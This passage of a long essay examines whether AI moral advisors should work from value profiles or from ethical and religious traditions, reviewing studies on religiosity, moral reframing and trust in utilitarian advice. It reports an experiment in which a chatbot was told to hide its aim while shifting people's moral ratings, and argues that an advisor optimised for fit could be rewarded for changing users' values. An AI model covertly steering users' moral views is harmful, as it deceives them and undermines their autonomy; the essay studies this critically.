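- Theories that give different people different aims. A side constraint tells me not to violate rights and tells you not to violate them, which can lead us to rank the same two outcomes differently.
- Theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A complete ranking of a limited number of options always has at least one at the top.
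- Theories in which an option can become right when a different alternative disappears. Suppose any option is acceptable if it provides at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. If the options provide 100, 80 and 120 units, the option with 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced by 60, the option with 80 becomes right, although the 100 was available both times.

Howard disputes the first limit in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that constraints on individuals are consistent with values that everyone shares. A designer can mostly ignore that dispute, because an advisor needs a ranking only for the person who is asking. Dilemmas matter more in practice. The daughter may believe that she will wrong someone whatever she does, and a table in which home care wins by 85 to 77 doesn't show that. The advisor would need a way to tell her that even the better option involves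 a wrong.

### What the reply costs

Consequentializing can therefore reproduce the verdicts of many theories, and perhaps of many traditions. But it gives little support to the idea that a tradition is a set of weights on Schwartz's values. It ranks whole outcomes, and Brown deliberately leaves open whether the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the goodness of its parts. Even if the parts can be summed, the dimensions are likely to be ones such as "commandments that I break" or "promises that I break now". Neither Schwartz's ten values nor the six moral foundations include these, so a questionnaire score can't supply their weights.

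The ranking may also depend on existing verdicts. If a designer builds it by putting whatever Confucians permit above whatever they forbid, the designer first has to find out what they permit. The ranking then can't help with a new case, such as a promise to a father who has forgotten it, until a Confucian has worked out the answer some other way.

Moral theories can also be recast in terms other than consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure minus pain. The result has a Kantian form and utilitarian verdicts, but few people would conclude that utilitarianism had been Kantian all along. Translating Confucian verdicts into a value function is equally weak evidence that Confucianism was a value function to begin with.

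Some philosophers accept these drawbacks because the translation is useful. Seth Lazar consequentialized his own non-consequentialist theory so that he could apply the mathematics of decision theory to cases in which people don't know all the facts. An advisor could do something similar if the daughter doesn't know how long her father will live. But Lazar was concerned with verdicts, and advocates of this approach admit that it can misrepresent how a theory explains them.

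Rebuilding a tradition from value weights need not lose the tradition's reasons. W. D. Ross objected that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, so its badness can't explain why it is wrong. Christopher Howard argues that a consequentialized theory gives the wrong reason not to kill one person to save five, because it appeals to the agent's wish for clean hands when it should appeal to the victim's value. Portmore replies that the victim's value can explain why the agent ought to prefer not to kill. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, on Daily Nous, he likewise traces such restrictions to a duty to respect persons.

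If Portmore is right, a consequentialized theory can keep its reasons, but they explain the ranking and are not part of the numbers. A designer would have to store the reasons separately and show them to the daughter, who might also need them to tell when the advice should change. Suppose she learns that her father, while he was still well, told her brother that he no longer held her to the promise. If the promise binds her because of what she owes her father, his words may release her, but she could not learn this from a score of −10 for breaking a promise.

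### Whether religions have distinct value profiles

If traditions were sets of weights, one might expect their followers to have different value profiles. Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle (2004), in *Values and religiosity*, offer some evidence on this for three religions. They combined 21 samples, with 8,551 people in 15 countries, and calculated how strongly being religious correlates with each of Schwartz's ten values:

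| Value | Jews | Catholics | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Conformity | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Security | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Benevolence | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Power | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Achievement | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Universalism | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Stimulation | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Self-direction | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Hedonism | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.26 |

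The columns are very similar. On a measure of agreement that is 1 when two lists have the same order, Jews and Catholics score 0.91, Jews and Muslims 0.73, and Catholics and Muslims 0.64. A "devout Jewish" advisor and a "devout Catholic" one built by shifting an average person's profile in these directions would give much the same advice, although the two religions have different laws and different ideas about who may interpret them.

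The biggest difference is in universalism, and it may depend more on country than on religion. The average correlation between religiosity and universalism was −0.26 across Mediterranean countries, including Israel and Turkey, and about zero elsewhere. Even among Christians, it was −0.27 in four Mediterranean countries and −0.06 in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Earlier studies cited by Saroglou and colleagues found no difference between Catholics and Protestants in the same country. Part of the strong correlation between religiosity and tradition also comes from the questionnaire, which counts being "devout" toward that value. Without that item, the correlation was about 0.25 in the studies that checked.

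These figures compare more religious people with less religious people in the same samples. They do not give the average profile of a Catholic or a Muslim, and two religions could have the same effect on people whose values differed to begin with. Only 255 of the participants were in the Muslim samples, and the analysis includes no Confucians, Buddhists or Hindus. The study therefore doesn't rule out distinct profiles, but it suggests that a person's value profile is a better guide to how religious they are than to which religion they follow.

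### Lessons that fit no value

Another way to test a list of values is to see what people say without one. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated them into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, which produced 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392. The same two models then labeled every moral with any of Schwartz's ten values that it expressed. These are the shares that fitted none of them:

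| Model that did the labeling | Human-written morals | Model-written morals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Schwartz's list might therefore miss more than a third of the lessons people draw from stories, or only about a twentieth. No people checked the labels, so the study can't settle which figure is closer. In both models' labels, human morals fall outside the list much more often than model-written ones. Some of this difference could arise because the researchers replaced about 12% of the human morals for looking too much like AI output. The morals they removed may have been the ones that fitted Schwartz's values best.

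Some morals describe how life goes and recommend no particular goal, so a moral that fits no value on the list doesn't necessarily show that a value is missing. One person, for example, summed up a Korean story as "Fate takes strange paths". Traditions contain many such teachings. A Stoic might tell the daughter that her father's illness is not under her control but that her response to it is. She could find this more helpful than any other advice she has heard, yet it would be hard to file under security, benevolence or any other value on the list.

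A language model may also lose such teachings when it retells a tradition's stories. Wu and Piper found that the morals the leading models drew from stories varied less between languages than the morals people drew. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in its morals for 12 of the 14 languages, even though it was prompted to answer as a native speaker from each country. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, so a designer who relied on users' ratings might not notice the loss.

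### What a profile leaves out

In *Believing, Bonding, Behaving, and Belonging*, Saroglou proposes that religion has the four basic dimensions listed in the title. A value profile is mainly relevant to behaving. It may reflect the others indirectly, but it doesn't record what someone believes about death, which rituals they take part in or which community they belong to.

A set of value weights also contains no texts or precedents. The passage in the *Classic of Filial Piety* gives the daughter a reason to ask whether, as a good child, she should follow her father's wish. Aquinas's exception for changed circumstances gives her a precedent to consider.

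Authorities matter when a tradition lets particular people settle a question. Jewish law, for instance, lets a sage or a panel of three release someone from a vow. If the daughter is an observant Jew, she may want to know whether this applies to a promise she made to her father, and she would need to ask someone with the right training. The advisor might infer from her high score for tradition that the question is important to her, but would have to get the answer from Jewish law.

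Practices can affect the decision, too. Two care homes might look equal on every value, but one might have no kosher kitchen, or no one to pray with her father on the Sabbath. These facts could decide which home she chooses, or whether she considers a care home at all.

Not all advice needs this material. If the daughter follows no religion and wants help understanding what is at stake, a short list of values and some facts about local care homes may be enough. She can also use the Stoic's remark or the Confucian's question without joining either school. But someone who asks what their own tradition requires needs its texts, its past decisions and sometimes a person with the authority to interpret them. A designer could attach all of these to a value profile, but the advisor would then be consulting the tradition, and the weights would affect little beyond what the advisor mentions first.

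## Whether a value profile should guide what a person does

Even a questionnaire that measured someone's values perfectly might not show what they should do, because people can care about the wrong things, or too little about the right ones.

### A son who ranks power first

Suppose a man has to choose a care home for his father, who has dementia. One home is kind and well staffed. The other is legal but bleak, and costs half as much. The son will inherit whatever his father doesn't spend. On Schwartz's scale he ranks power, which includes control over resources, far above benevolence. With invented numbers, a value weighting might look like this:

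| Value | Importance to him | Good home | Cheap home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 21 | 50 |

The advisor would recommend the cheap home even if the good one scored a perfect 10 for benevolence. Centering changes the weights to 2.5 and −2.5, so the good home loses points for being kind. If two homes cost the same, the advisor would then recommend the less kind one.

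Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method doesn't add up totals, but it would still tell the model to stress power and play down benevolence. The advice might be milder in practice because models are hard to steer toward values like power, but the method's failure to work as intended is a weak defense of it.

The profile may describe the son accurately, but advice based on it counts his father's interests only as far as the son cares about them, and his father is the one who would suffer from the decision. The profile may also omit some of the son's own moral views, because the questionnaire covers which people he resembles and not what he thinks he owes anyone. Many people who like being in charge look after their parents well, and he may believe that he owes his father a decent home even though he would rather have the money.

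### Working from the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu would start from the moral principles a user accepts, which may differ from the user's strongest desires. They argue that people often fail to meet their own standards. A shopper who cares about animals has no time to find out how the hens lived, and racist intuitions still distort the judgments of people committed to equality. The software they propose would correct for both problems.

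Giubilini and Savulescu model their advisor on the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952, an imaginary judge who knows all the nonmoral facts, has no personal stake and feels no distorting emotions. Unlike Firth's observer, their advisor adjusts its verdicts to each person's principles, because they want it to respect people's autonomy.

They expect users to question the results. Someone who wants to help others as effectively as possible might learn that this means giving away half their income. That person could decide that they should give more than they had thought, settle on giving a third of their income, or conclude that the principle is too demanding. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and particular judgments to fit each other "reflective equilibrium".

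Giubilini and Savulescu also raise the objection that such an advisor would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. They propose that experts build in "moral filters", which might stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal. They compare the filters to the basic rules of liberal societies, which protect people's lives whether or not everyone accepts the rules. They admit that the filters would occasionally be wrong, since stealing to save someone from starvation may be justified. They concede that reflecting on the advice won't make people more moral unless they already have some basic commitment to being moral.

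A filter against theft would stop the advisor from helping the son empty his father's bank account, but it would probably still allow the advisor to recommend the cheap home. Designers could add a filter against neglecting one's parents, then others for similar cases. Each filter would base the decision less on the son's principles and more on the experts', which weakens the claim that the advisor respects his autonomy.

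Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that an advisor could take account of other people's values, for example by reminding a user that their partner is vegetarian before they book a restaurant. This might help the father more, since he could have recorded his wishes about care homes while he was well. Someone would still have to decide how much those wishes count against the son's, and they couldn't work that out from either man's profile.

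### More consistent, but better?

In an essay for 3 Quarks Daily, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2019) first considers advisors whose designers choose the values, and whose users may be unable to find out what the designers meant by each one. Even a phone's directions to the nearest station depend on assumptions about which paths people may take, and perhaps on commercial interests. Letting users enter and define their own values might solve this. A vegetarian, for example, would have to specify whether she wants a meal without meat or a restaurant that serves none. But Klenk finds it unclear how such a device would improve moral decisions rather than just help people satisfy their preferences more consistently.

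This is a strong objection to an advisor that follows a profile. Consistency helps the shopper because concern for hens is good, but it could make the son worse. Suppose he visits his father every Sunday, although the visits do nothing for the power or wealth he values. An advisor that pointed out the inconsistency would be encouraging him to stop. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that he might be shocked to see his priorities spelled out and decide to change them. He might, but the improvement would then come from a moral sense that his profile had missed.

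O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, distinguish between bringing people's decisions into line with their values and making those decisions morally better. Aligning decisions with a person's core values will often improve them morally if those values are roughly sound, but may make them worse if the values are badly misguided.

They also doubt that users could check whether an assistant was following their values. Its designers decide which options it presents and in what order, and a company may have reasons to nudge people. An assistant could be free of other people's values only if the user had built all of it.

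### Reasons and records

O'Neill and colleagues illustrate another problem using the example of Flora, who is thinking about giving up meat when her grandmother cooks her a chicken. Suppose Flora should eat it, given her values. If she does so only because the assistant recommended it, she may not realize she owes her grandmother some appreciation for the effort. She will also be no better at deciding next time, which is what worries Landes and colleagues about deference. Some philosophers would add that her action isn't fully moral, because she doesn't understand the reasons for it.

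O'Neill and colleagues expected such systems to be too complex for anyone to translate their workings into reasons. Chatbots now readily give reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the advice. But a value profile can't provide the kind of reason Flora lacks. If the daughter asks why she should keep her promise, "because dependability is your highest value" explains why the advisor chose that answer for her, but not what she owes her father.

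The scores are also sensitive. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know whether a tenant respects property, and someone who wonders whether their fiancée secretly approves of occasional cheating. Criminals could use moral data for blackmail, and governments could use it to find dissidents. With enough profiles, an organization could predict the views of people who had never used an assistant. Many countries specially protect records of religion and voting, and a moral profile might reveal something about both.

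Scores are easy to misread, too. If the daughter and her brother went to court over their father's care, her brother's lawyer could make her negative score for "caring" sound damning, though a negative centered score means only that she rated caring below her average for all the values. Replacing the questionnaire with conversation would not avoid the privacy problem, because chat logs may contain even more private material, although scores are easier to search, compare and sell.

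### Are loyalty, authority and purity moral goods?

Moral Foundations Theory has led to a political version of this dispute. In *A New Science of Morality, Part 1*, Haidt (2010) accepts that moral psychology is descriptive, but thinks psychologists can't ignore other people's moralities the way chemists can ignore ancient chemistry. He thinks they should listen if an evangelical Christian complains that the field has left out her morality.

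In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) asked 1,613 people how relevant various concerns were to deciding what is right or wrong. Extreme liberals rated harm and fairness far above loyalty, authority and purity, while extreme conservatives rated all five about equally. Haidt and Graham concluded that liberals often fail to recognize conservatives' concerns as moral ones. They also partly defended those concerns, arguing that people should give a long-lasting institution the benefit of the doubt because it has probably met some human need, even if nobody can explain which.

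In *What Makes People Vote Republican?*, Haidt (2008) argued that most liberals reduce morality to how individuals behave toward one another. In his view, morality also holds groups together, sustains the institutions they depend on, and asks people to live in a "sanctified and noble way". This is plausible as a description of what people moralize, but as advice it implies that liberals are missing real moral goods, which no survey of what people care about could establish.

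The Monkey Cage's *Jost Haidt* (2012) quotes a critical review by the psychologist John Jost, who asked why some people think it morally good to obey authority and favor their own group while others are skeptical. Jost and two colleagues later proposed an answer based on data in which authoritarianism statistically accounted for conservatives' higher scores on loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals' higher scores on care and fairness reflected their weaker support for some groups dominating others. People who scored high on loyalty, authority and purity also tended to be more hostile to other groups and more supportive of discrimination, so the researchers questioned whether psychologists should treat these preferences as moral. *Mapping the Connections between Politics and Morality* (2013) also links these three values to a preference for conformity and a belief that the world is dangerous.

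Haidt and Graham had answered an earlier version of this criticism, in which Jost and others explained conservatism partly as a way to reduce fear and justify inequality. They agreed that such motives shape much of conservative thinking, but said that many of conservatives' motives are moral, as many of liberals' are. They also denied wanting academics to praise favoritism toward one's own group. In a 2016 letter to The New York Review of Books, Haidt and the psychologist Steven Pinker said that psychology can't determine what is right, though it can help people decide which intuitions to distrust, such as the disgust people once felt at interracial marriage and blood transfusions.

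Jost's findings should worry a designer who wants to use the scores as weights. A high loyalty score might come from devotion to one's country or from dislike of foreigners, and an advisor that gave loyalty more weight either way would sometimes reinforce a prejudice. But the findings don't show that the three foundations are bad guides. An authoritarian could be right that children should respect their parents, and some overlap with the authority foundation is built in, because questionnaires on authoritarianism also ask about obedience and tradition.

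Graham and colleagues caution that the foundations "are not the finished moralities". They note that obedience can be a virtue among American social conservatives and a vice among liberals. They also suggest that virtues of care mattered less in classical Sparta and Nazi Germany than they do among Buddhists. The theory can describe a Nazi's profile as accurately as a Buddhist's, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

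### What a defender of profiles can say

Being traditional doesn't justify a practice either. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, so survival is weak evidence that a practice is right. Haidt and Graham didn't treat survival as decisive, and predicted that marriage would become a better and stronger institution where gay couples could marry. The son could also look for a school of thought that suits him, such as ethical egoism, which holds that everyone should pursue their own interests.

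This reply shows that replacing profiles with traditions would not solve the whole problem. But an egoist has to give an argument, which the son can examine and a Kantian or Confucian mentor can dispute, while the son's score of 6 for power comes with no argument.

Defenders of profiles can also argue that a profile need not rank the user's reasons. An advisor could show every user the same headings, so that the son would have to read about his father's comfort as well as his own inheritance. It could even put benevolence first because he scores low on it and is likely to neglect it. O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar assistant, which reminds Flora to think about her grandmother's feelings because she has regretted overlooking a cook's feelings before.

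This seems the best use of a profile in moral advice, but it doesn't make the advice neutral. Flora already believes that her grandmother's feelings matter, while the son may not think his father's comfort matters much. A designer who lists the father's comfort first anyway is making a moral judgment that the son's profile doesn't support. The order of a list can also influence people, even when its items have no weights.

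### When the advice changes the profile

An advisor that follows a profile treats the person's values as settled before the conversation starts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the conversation itself can change moral judgments.

The researchers recruited 53 people, averaging about 23 years old, through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight one-sentence stories, such as one about a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, then spent five minutes talking to a chatbot. For four of the stories, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was 5. It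 was instructed to appear neutral and not to reveal its aim. For the other four stories, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

Participants rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later. These are the average ratings:

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
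| Stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often express such changes as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of the scores' spread, and they conventionally call 0.8 large. For stricter judgments, Teng and colleagues report a d of 1.58 just after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, though their abstract gives the second figure as 2.07. For leniency, they report 0.83 and 1.05. These figures look too high for the published averages. Dividing each change by the typical spread of the ratings gives about 0.95 at both times for strictness, and roughly 0.6 and 0.7 for leniency, which are still substantial effects for a five-minute conversation.

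Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The evidence that the effects lasted is also weaker than the evidence that they occurred. The chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. To check for this, the researchers looked at stories whose ratings had also started above or below 5 but were followed by unrelated chats. Those ratings showed no significant drift right after the chat, but two weeks later the high ones had fallen without any persuasion. Thinking about an act for five minutes might also make people more moderate, and the unrelated chats can't rule that out because they were about cats and dogs.

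Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice the persuasion and still like the chatbot. The experiment measured judgments of eight acts, not value profiles, so it does not show that anyone came to care less about loyalty or more about fairness. Views on how much to punish the wrongdoers changed less consistently.

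If longer conversations can change a person's value profile, an advisor judged by how well its advice fits that profile can succeed by changing the profile. Suppose the daughter initially ranks dependability first. Over several weeks, the advisor dwells on her exhaustion and her father's falls. She retakes the questionnaire and now ranks security first, so the advisor recommends the care home. The advice fits her new profile, but if the advisor had spent those weeks praising people who keep their promises, advice to keep him at home might have fitted just as well. A high score for fit doesn't show whether the advisor adapted to her values or changed them. A company that trained its advisor to maximize fit over many months could therefore end up rewarding it for changing people's values, especially if arguments that match a person's values are more persuasive.

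The advisor could keep using her original profile, but that would tie her to values she may have good reason to revise. For example, looking after her father may have taught her how frightened he is at night. Giubilini and Savulescu want advisors to prompt people to rethink their principles, and hope that an advisor might eventually become a persuader. But they admit that users would judge the advisor's answers by the same criteria they had given it. O'Neill and colleagues warn that an assistant might change someone's values without their noticing, or might hold back their moral growth.

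Comparing the daughter's old and new profiles can show that she has changed, but not whether the change was good. To judge that, she would have to consider how it came about, including whether she learned something true and heard the case for the other side. An advisor could help by keeping dated copies of her profile, showing her what has changed and being open about what it is arguing for. A mentor that calls itself Confucian already gives her some idea of where its arguments will lead. But openness may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias.

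## How people respond to advice framed by values or by traditions

There seems to be no published trial that gives people the same dilemmas organized both by values and by traditions. Researchers have tested the two framings separately. Some studies vary which of a person's values an advisor appeals to, and others vary whether the advisor argues like a utilitarian.

### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons

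Park and colleagues asked whether people want an advisor to reach the decision their values favor, to argue from their values, or both. After completing the 21-item questionnaire, 121 adults in the United States and United Kingdom read eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma set two of Schwartz's values against each other. For each option, GPT-5.5 had written an argument from each of the two values.

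In one dilemma, the user's best friend, Maya, is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the user is burned out and has an important presentation on Monday. The four replies made roughly these arguments:

| | Appeals to benevolence | Appeals to achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya has always been there for you and needs you now | Handling a full schedule calmly builds your reputation |
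| Stay home and prepare | You would be too worn out to be good company, and can give her real attention later | A strong presentation protects your standing at work |

The researchers assumed that someone who scores higher on benevolence than on achievement favors going to the party. That person would see replies from three advisors. One matched both the decision and the reasons, recommending the party for Maya's sake. Another matched only the decision, recommending the party for the sake of the user's reputation. The third matched only the reasons, recommending staying home out of care for Maya. Nobody saw the fourth reply, which matched neither. Each advisor kept its role through all eight dilemmas, and participants knew the advisors only by color.

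When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked the reasons-only advisor 40% of the time, the fully matched one 31% and the decision-only one 29%. The reasons-only advisor's lead over each of the others was statistically significant but modest, since random choices would have given each advisor about a third of the picks.

The replies may matter more to a designer than the percentages, because they are further examples of a single value supporting either option, so a profile does not determine a recommendation. In a separate check, readers correctly identified the value in 88% of the replies that used one to argue for the less expected option. Some of these arguments are strained, such as going to a party to show professional discipline. But in the daughter's case, dependability could plausibly favor either keeping her father at home or finding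 him a good care home.

### Did people want an advisor that disagreed?

Park and colleagues suggest that people may like hearing the case for an alternative if it appeals to something they care about. That would be encouraging for moral advisors, but the experiment's results could have other explanations.

The researchers inferred each participant's favored decision from questionnaire scores instead of asking what the participant would do. In another dilemma, a friend who pays other musicians to perform at charity events keeps asking a pianist to play for free. The researchers would infer that someone who ranks benevolence above achievement would agree. But many kind people would ask for a fee, and the "reasons-only" advisor, which recommends charging to keep resentment out of the friendship, would match both their reasons and their actual decision.

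This advisor was also the only one of the three to recommend the other option. Without the missing fourth reply, the study can't show whether people liked its reasons or its recommendation. The other two advisors made the same recommendation, so comparing them isolates the effect of their reasons, and people chose them almost equally often. Even that result is hard to interpret, because readers often had trouble telling such pairs apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the difference between reasons for the same recommendation at 3.02 on average.

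The participants' values may have mattered too. About 88% of them ranked concern for others above personal success and power, and the preference for the reasons-only advisor was stronger in dilemmas about those values. In these dilemmas, that advisor usually recommended the choice that benefited the user and gave an unselfish reason for it. People may enjoy hearing that what suits them is also the kind thing to do. An advisor could tell the daughter that a truly dependable child would choose the care home. This may be correct, but her relief would not be evidence for it.

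The dilemmas were also unusual. Park and colleagues started with 200 everyday cases and kept only those in which the competing values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The two models that sorted the cases placed only 57 and 49 of them in this group. In one model's sorting, the most common conflict among the rest was between benevolence and security, which is close to the daughter's problem.

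Participants' choice of an advisor also doesn't show that the advisor helped them think well. The study did not measure whether they reconsidered anything, understood the dilemma better or could defend a decision afterward. In their written explanations, the most common reason for preferring an advisor, given by 31 of 95 people, was that it agreed with their own views.

### Asking for advice and handing over the task

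Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. For six tasks, such as apologizing to a friend or choosing among job applicants, they decided which advisor they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. For five messages from friends asking for advice, they decided whether to let an advisor draft the reply. This time they could also refuse all three.

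| Use of the advisor | Refused all three | Fully matched | Decision only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult on a personal message | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult on a decision affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft advice to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Send a personal message | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Make a decision affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

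The last three columns leave out refusals. Participants no longer preferred the reasons-only advisor, and no other advisor became a clear favorite. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the reasons-only advisor toward the fully matched one. Park and colleagues think people may pay more attention to an advisor's decisions when they are considering letting it act. But participants could look back only at a recap of the advisors' earlier answers, not at replies to the new tasks, so the change may have little to do with control.

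The increase in refusals is easier to interpret. On the same six tasks, people refused all three advisors 12% of the time when they would only consult an advisor and 38% of the time when it would act for them. All three were built from the participant's profile, so people can refuse to let an advisor act for them even when it matches their values.

People with stronger priorities were more likely to refuse. Among the third of participants whose competing values differed most in importance, participants refused in 41% of choices about drafting, compared with 16% among the third whose values differed least. This result is exploratory, but if it holds up, the people whose profiles are easiest for an advisor to follow are among the least willing to use one.

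### Arguments recast in someone's own values

The reasons-only advisor used a technique that political psychologists call moral reframing, which means appealing to a person's own values to argue for a position they tend to reject. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did much of the early research, reported in 2013 that an environmental message about purity and contamination largely eliminated the gap between American liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. In six studies published in 2015, they found that people tend to argue from their own values, and that arguments based on the other side's values are usually more persuasive. The issues included same-sex marriage, health care and military spending.

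Later work supports the basic finding but shows its limits. The systematic review *Framing Morality* reports that many studies found liberals more receptive to appeals to care and fairness, and conservatives more receptive to appeals to loyalty, authority and purity. However, appeals that didn't mention morality were sometimes at least as persuasive, and moral appeals sometimes backfired with people who knew little about the issue or strongly opposed the position.

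*Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, examines messages to conservative Christians about COVID-19 boosters and safe-sex education. Reframed messages sometimes made these readers angrier and more inclined to argue back. The dissertation questions whether moral foundations are a good stand-in for people's moral convictions. A message about purity may suit the average conservative Christian but not address a particular reader's reason for objecting. An advisor that talked to the daughter about "family loyalty" because she scored high on it could make the same mistake.

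Moral language can also make disagreements harder to settle. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 4,756 American adults, using messages opposing crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments persuaded people but also made them see the issue in more moral terms, which could make them less willing to compromise. Nonmoral arguments also persuaded people, but made them see the issue in less moral terms. If the daughter and her brother have to agree on a care home, an advisor that turns every difference into a conflict between loyalty and security might make that harder, when they may sometimes need to talk about staffing and cost instead.

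In all this research, the persuader starts with a conclusion and looks for values that will make people accept it, whereas a moral advisor is supposed to help someone find the conclusion. The same technique could help the daughter take an unwelcome option seriously, or help a company steer her toward its product. Human advocates may hesitate to use it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied 249 American liberals and found that opposition to the technique came from concerns about integrity. A language model can produce an argument from any value on request, so any such restraint has to come from its designers.

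### Do people trust a utilitarian?

The research on traditions is narrower, and most of it compares utilitarian advice with advice based on duties. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a dilemma, gave their own opinion, then saw a recommendation with a one-sentence justification. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either a human expert or an AI.

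The first study used dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In some, the death was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas away from several patients and into a room with one person. The utilitarian advisor appealed to the greater good and recommended the sacrifice. The other advisor said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

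People trusted the utilitarian advisor less when the death was the means but more when it was a side effect. This roughly matched their own opinions about the two kinds of case. Once the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the recommendation, people trusted the utilitarian advisor less in both kinds. They also trusted AI advisors less than human advisors who gave identical advice.

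The second study included a dilemma much closer to the daughter's. Janet has planned to spend a week rebuilding houses for a charity, but her mother is housebound after an operation and feels lonely. The utilitarian advisor told Janet to volunteer because that would make more people happy. The other told her to stay with her mother because people have special duties to those close to them. Across this dilemma and one about a donation, 67% of participants favored helping the person close by and 22% favored the greater good. People trusted the utilitarian less here too, but the difference disappeared after the adjustment for agreement. Apparently they trusted the utilitarian less only because they disagreed with the recommendation.

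A utilitarian mentor might therefore keep the daughter's trust if it recommended something she found reasonable. Myers and Everett did not test this directly, because they always paired each principle with its own recommendation. But a utilitarian could also tell Janet to stay home, because her mother needs her more than the charity does. An experiment like Park and colleagues' could pair the same recommendation with a utilitarian reason and a duty-based one, and see which advisor people trust. This would separate the effect of the reason from that of the recommendation better than adjusting for agreement afterward.

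The experiments also tested principles more than traditions. One sentence about the greater good contains very little of what Bentham's followers have argued, and the other advisor's sentence about duty could have come from a Kantian, a Catholic or someone who had never read any philosophy. People also may not trust all opponents of utilitarianism equally. In an earlier study that Myers and Everett cite, people trusted a "Kantian" who always followed the rules less than someone who respected others' wishes even when this meant breaking a moral norm.

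In the last two studies, participants compared advisors across three versions of a dilemma. In the larger study, a man can stop a bomb from killing five people only by killing a colleague. One variation replaced the man with a woman, and another raised the number of people at risk to about 1,000. Participants most trusted the advisor that always advised against killing. An advisor that changed its answer only when 1,000 lives were at stake earned about as much trust as one that always recommended killing. Participants least trusted the advisor that changed its answer only when the killer was a woman.

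When participants guessed which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one that always recommended killing. In the second study, people had also been more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice, and they tended to trust surprising advice less. A chatbot that gives Kantian or Confucian advice may therefore have to overcome people's expectation that machines judge actions only by their consequences.

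### Trusting an advisor and following it

Low trust doesn't necessarily make advice less influential. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies of how advice changes moral decisions. None found a meaningful difference in influence between AI and human advisors.

In the first study, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice based on duty reliably led more people to choose the option that duty favored. Utilitarian advice had little effect. If this pattern holds for fuller arguments, a library of mentors that gives each tradition equal space would not give each equal influence. But in this study, too, each principle was tied to a particular recommendation, so the difference may only mean that people are easier to talk out of killing someone than into it.

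Wolff's second study used 20 everyday dilemmas, and both selfish and unselfish advice changed people's decisions. In the third, participants saw advice from a human and an AI at the same time. They mostly followed the advice when the two sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, participants were influenced by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, rather than by who gave it. In the fourth, people decided before they saw any advice. Many reversed their decisions when the advice opposed them, especially in everyday dilemmas. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice as a shortcut to save effort.

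Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how much the reasons given in moral advice contribute to its influence. In their first study, 189 people read advice on six similar dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the advice was equally persuasive under either name.

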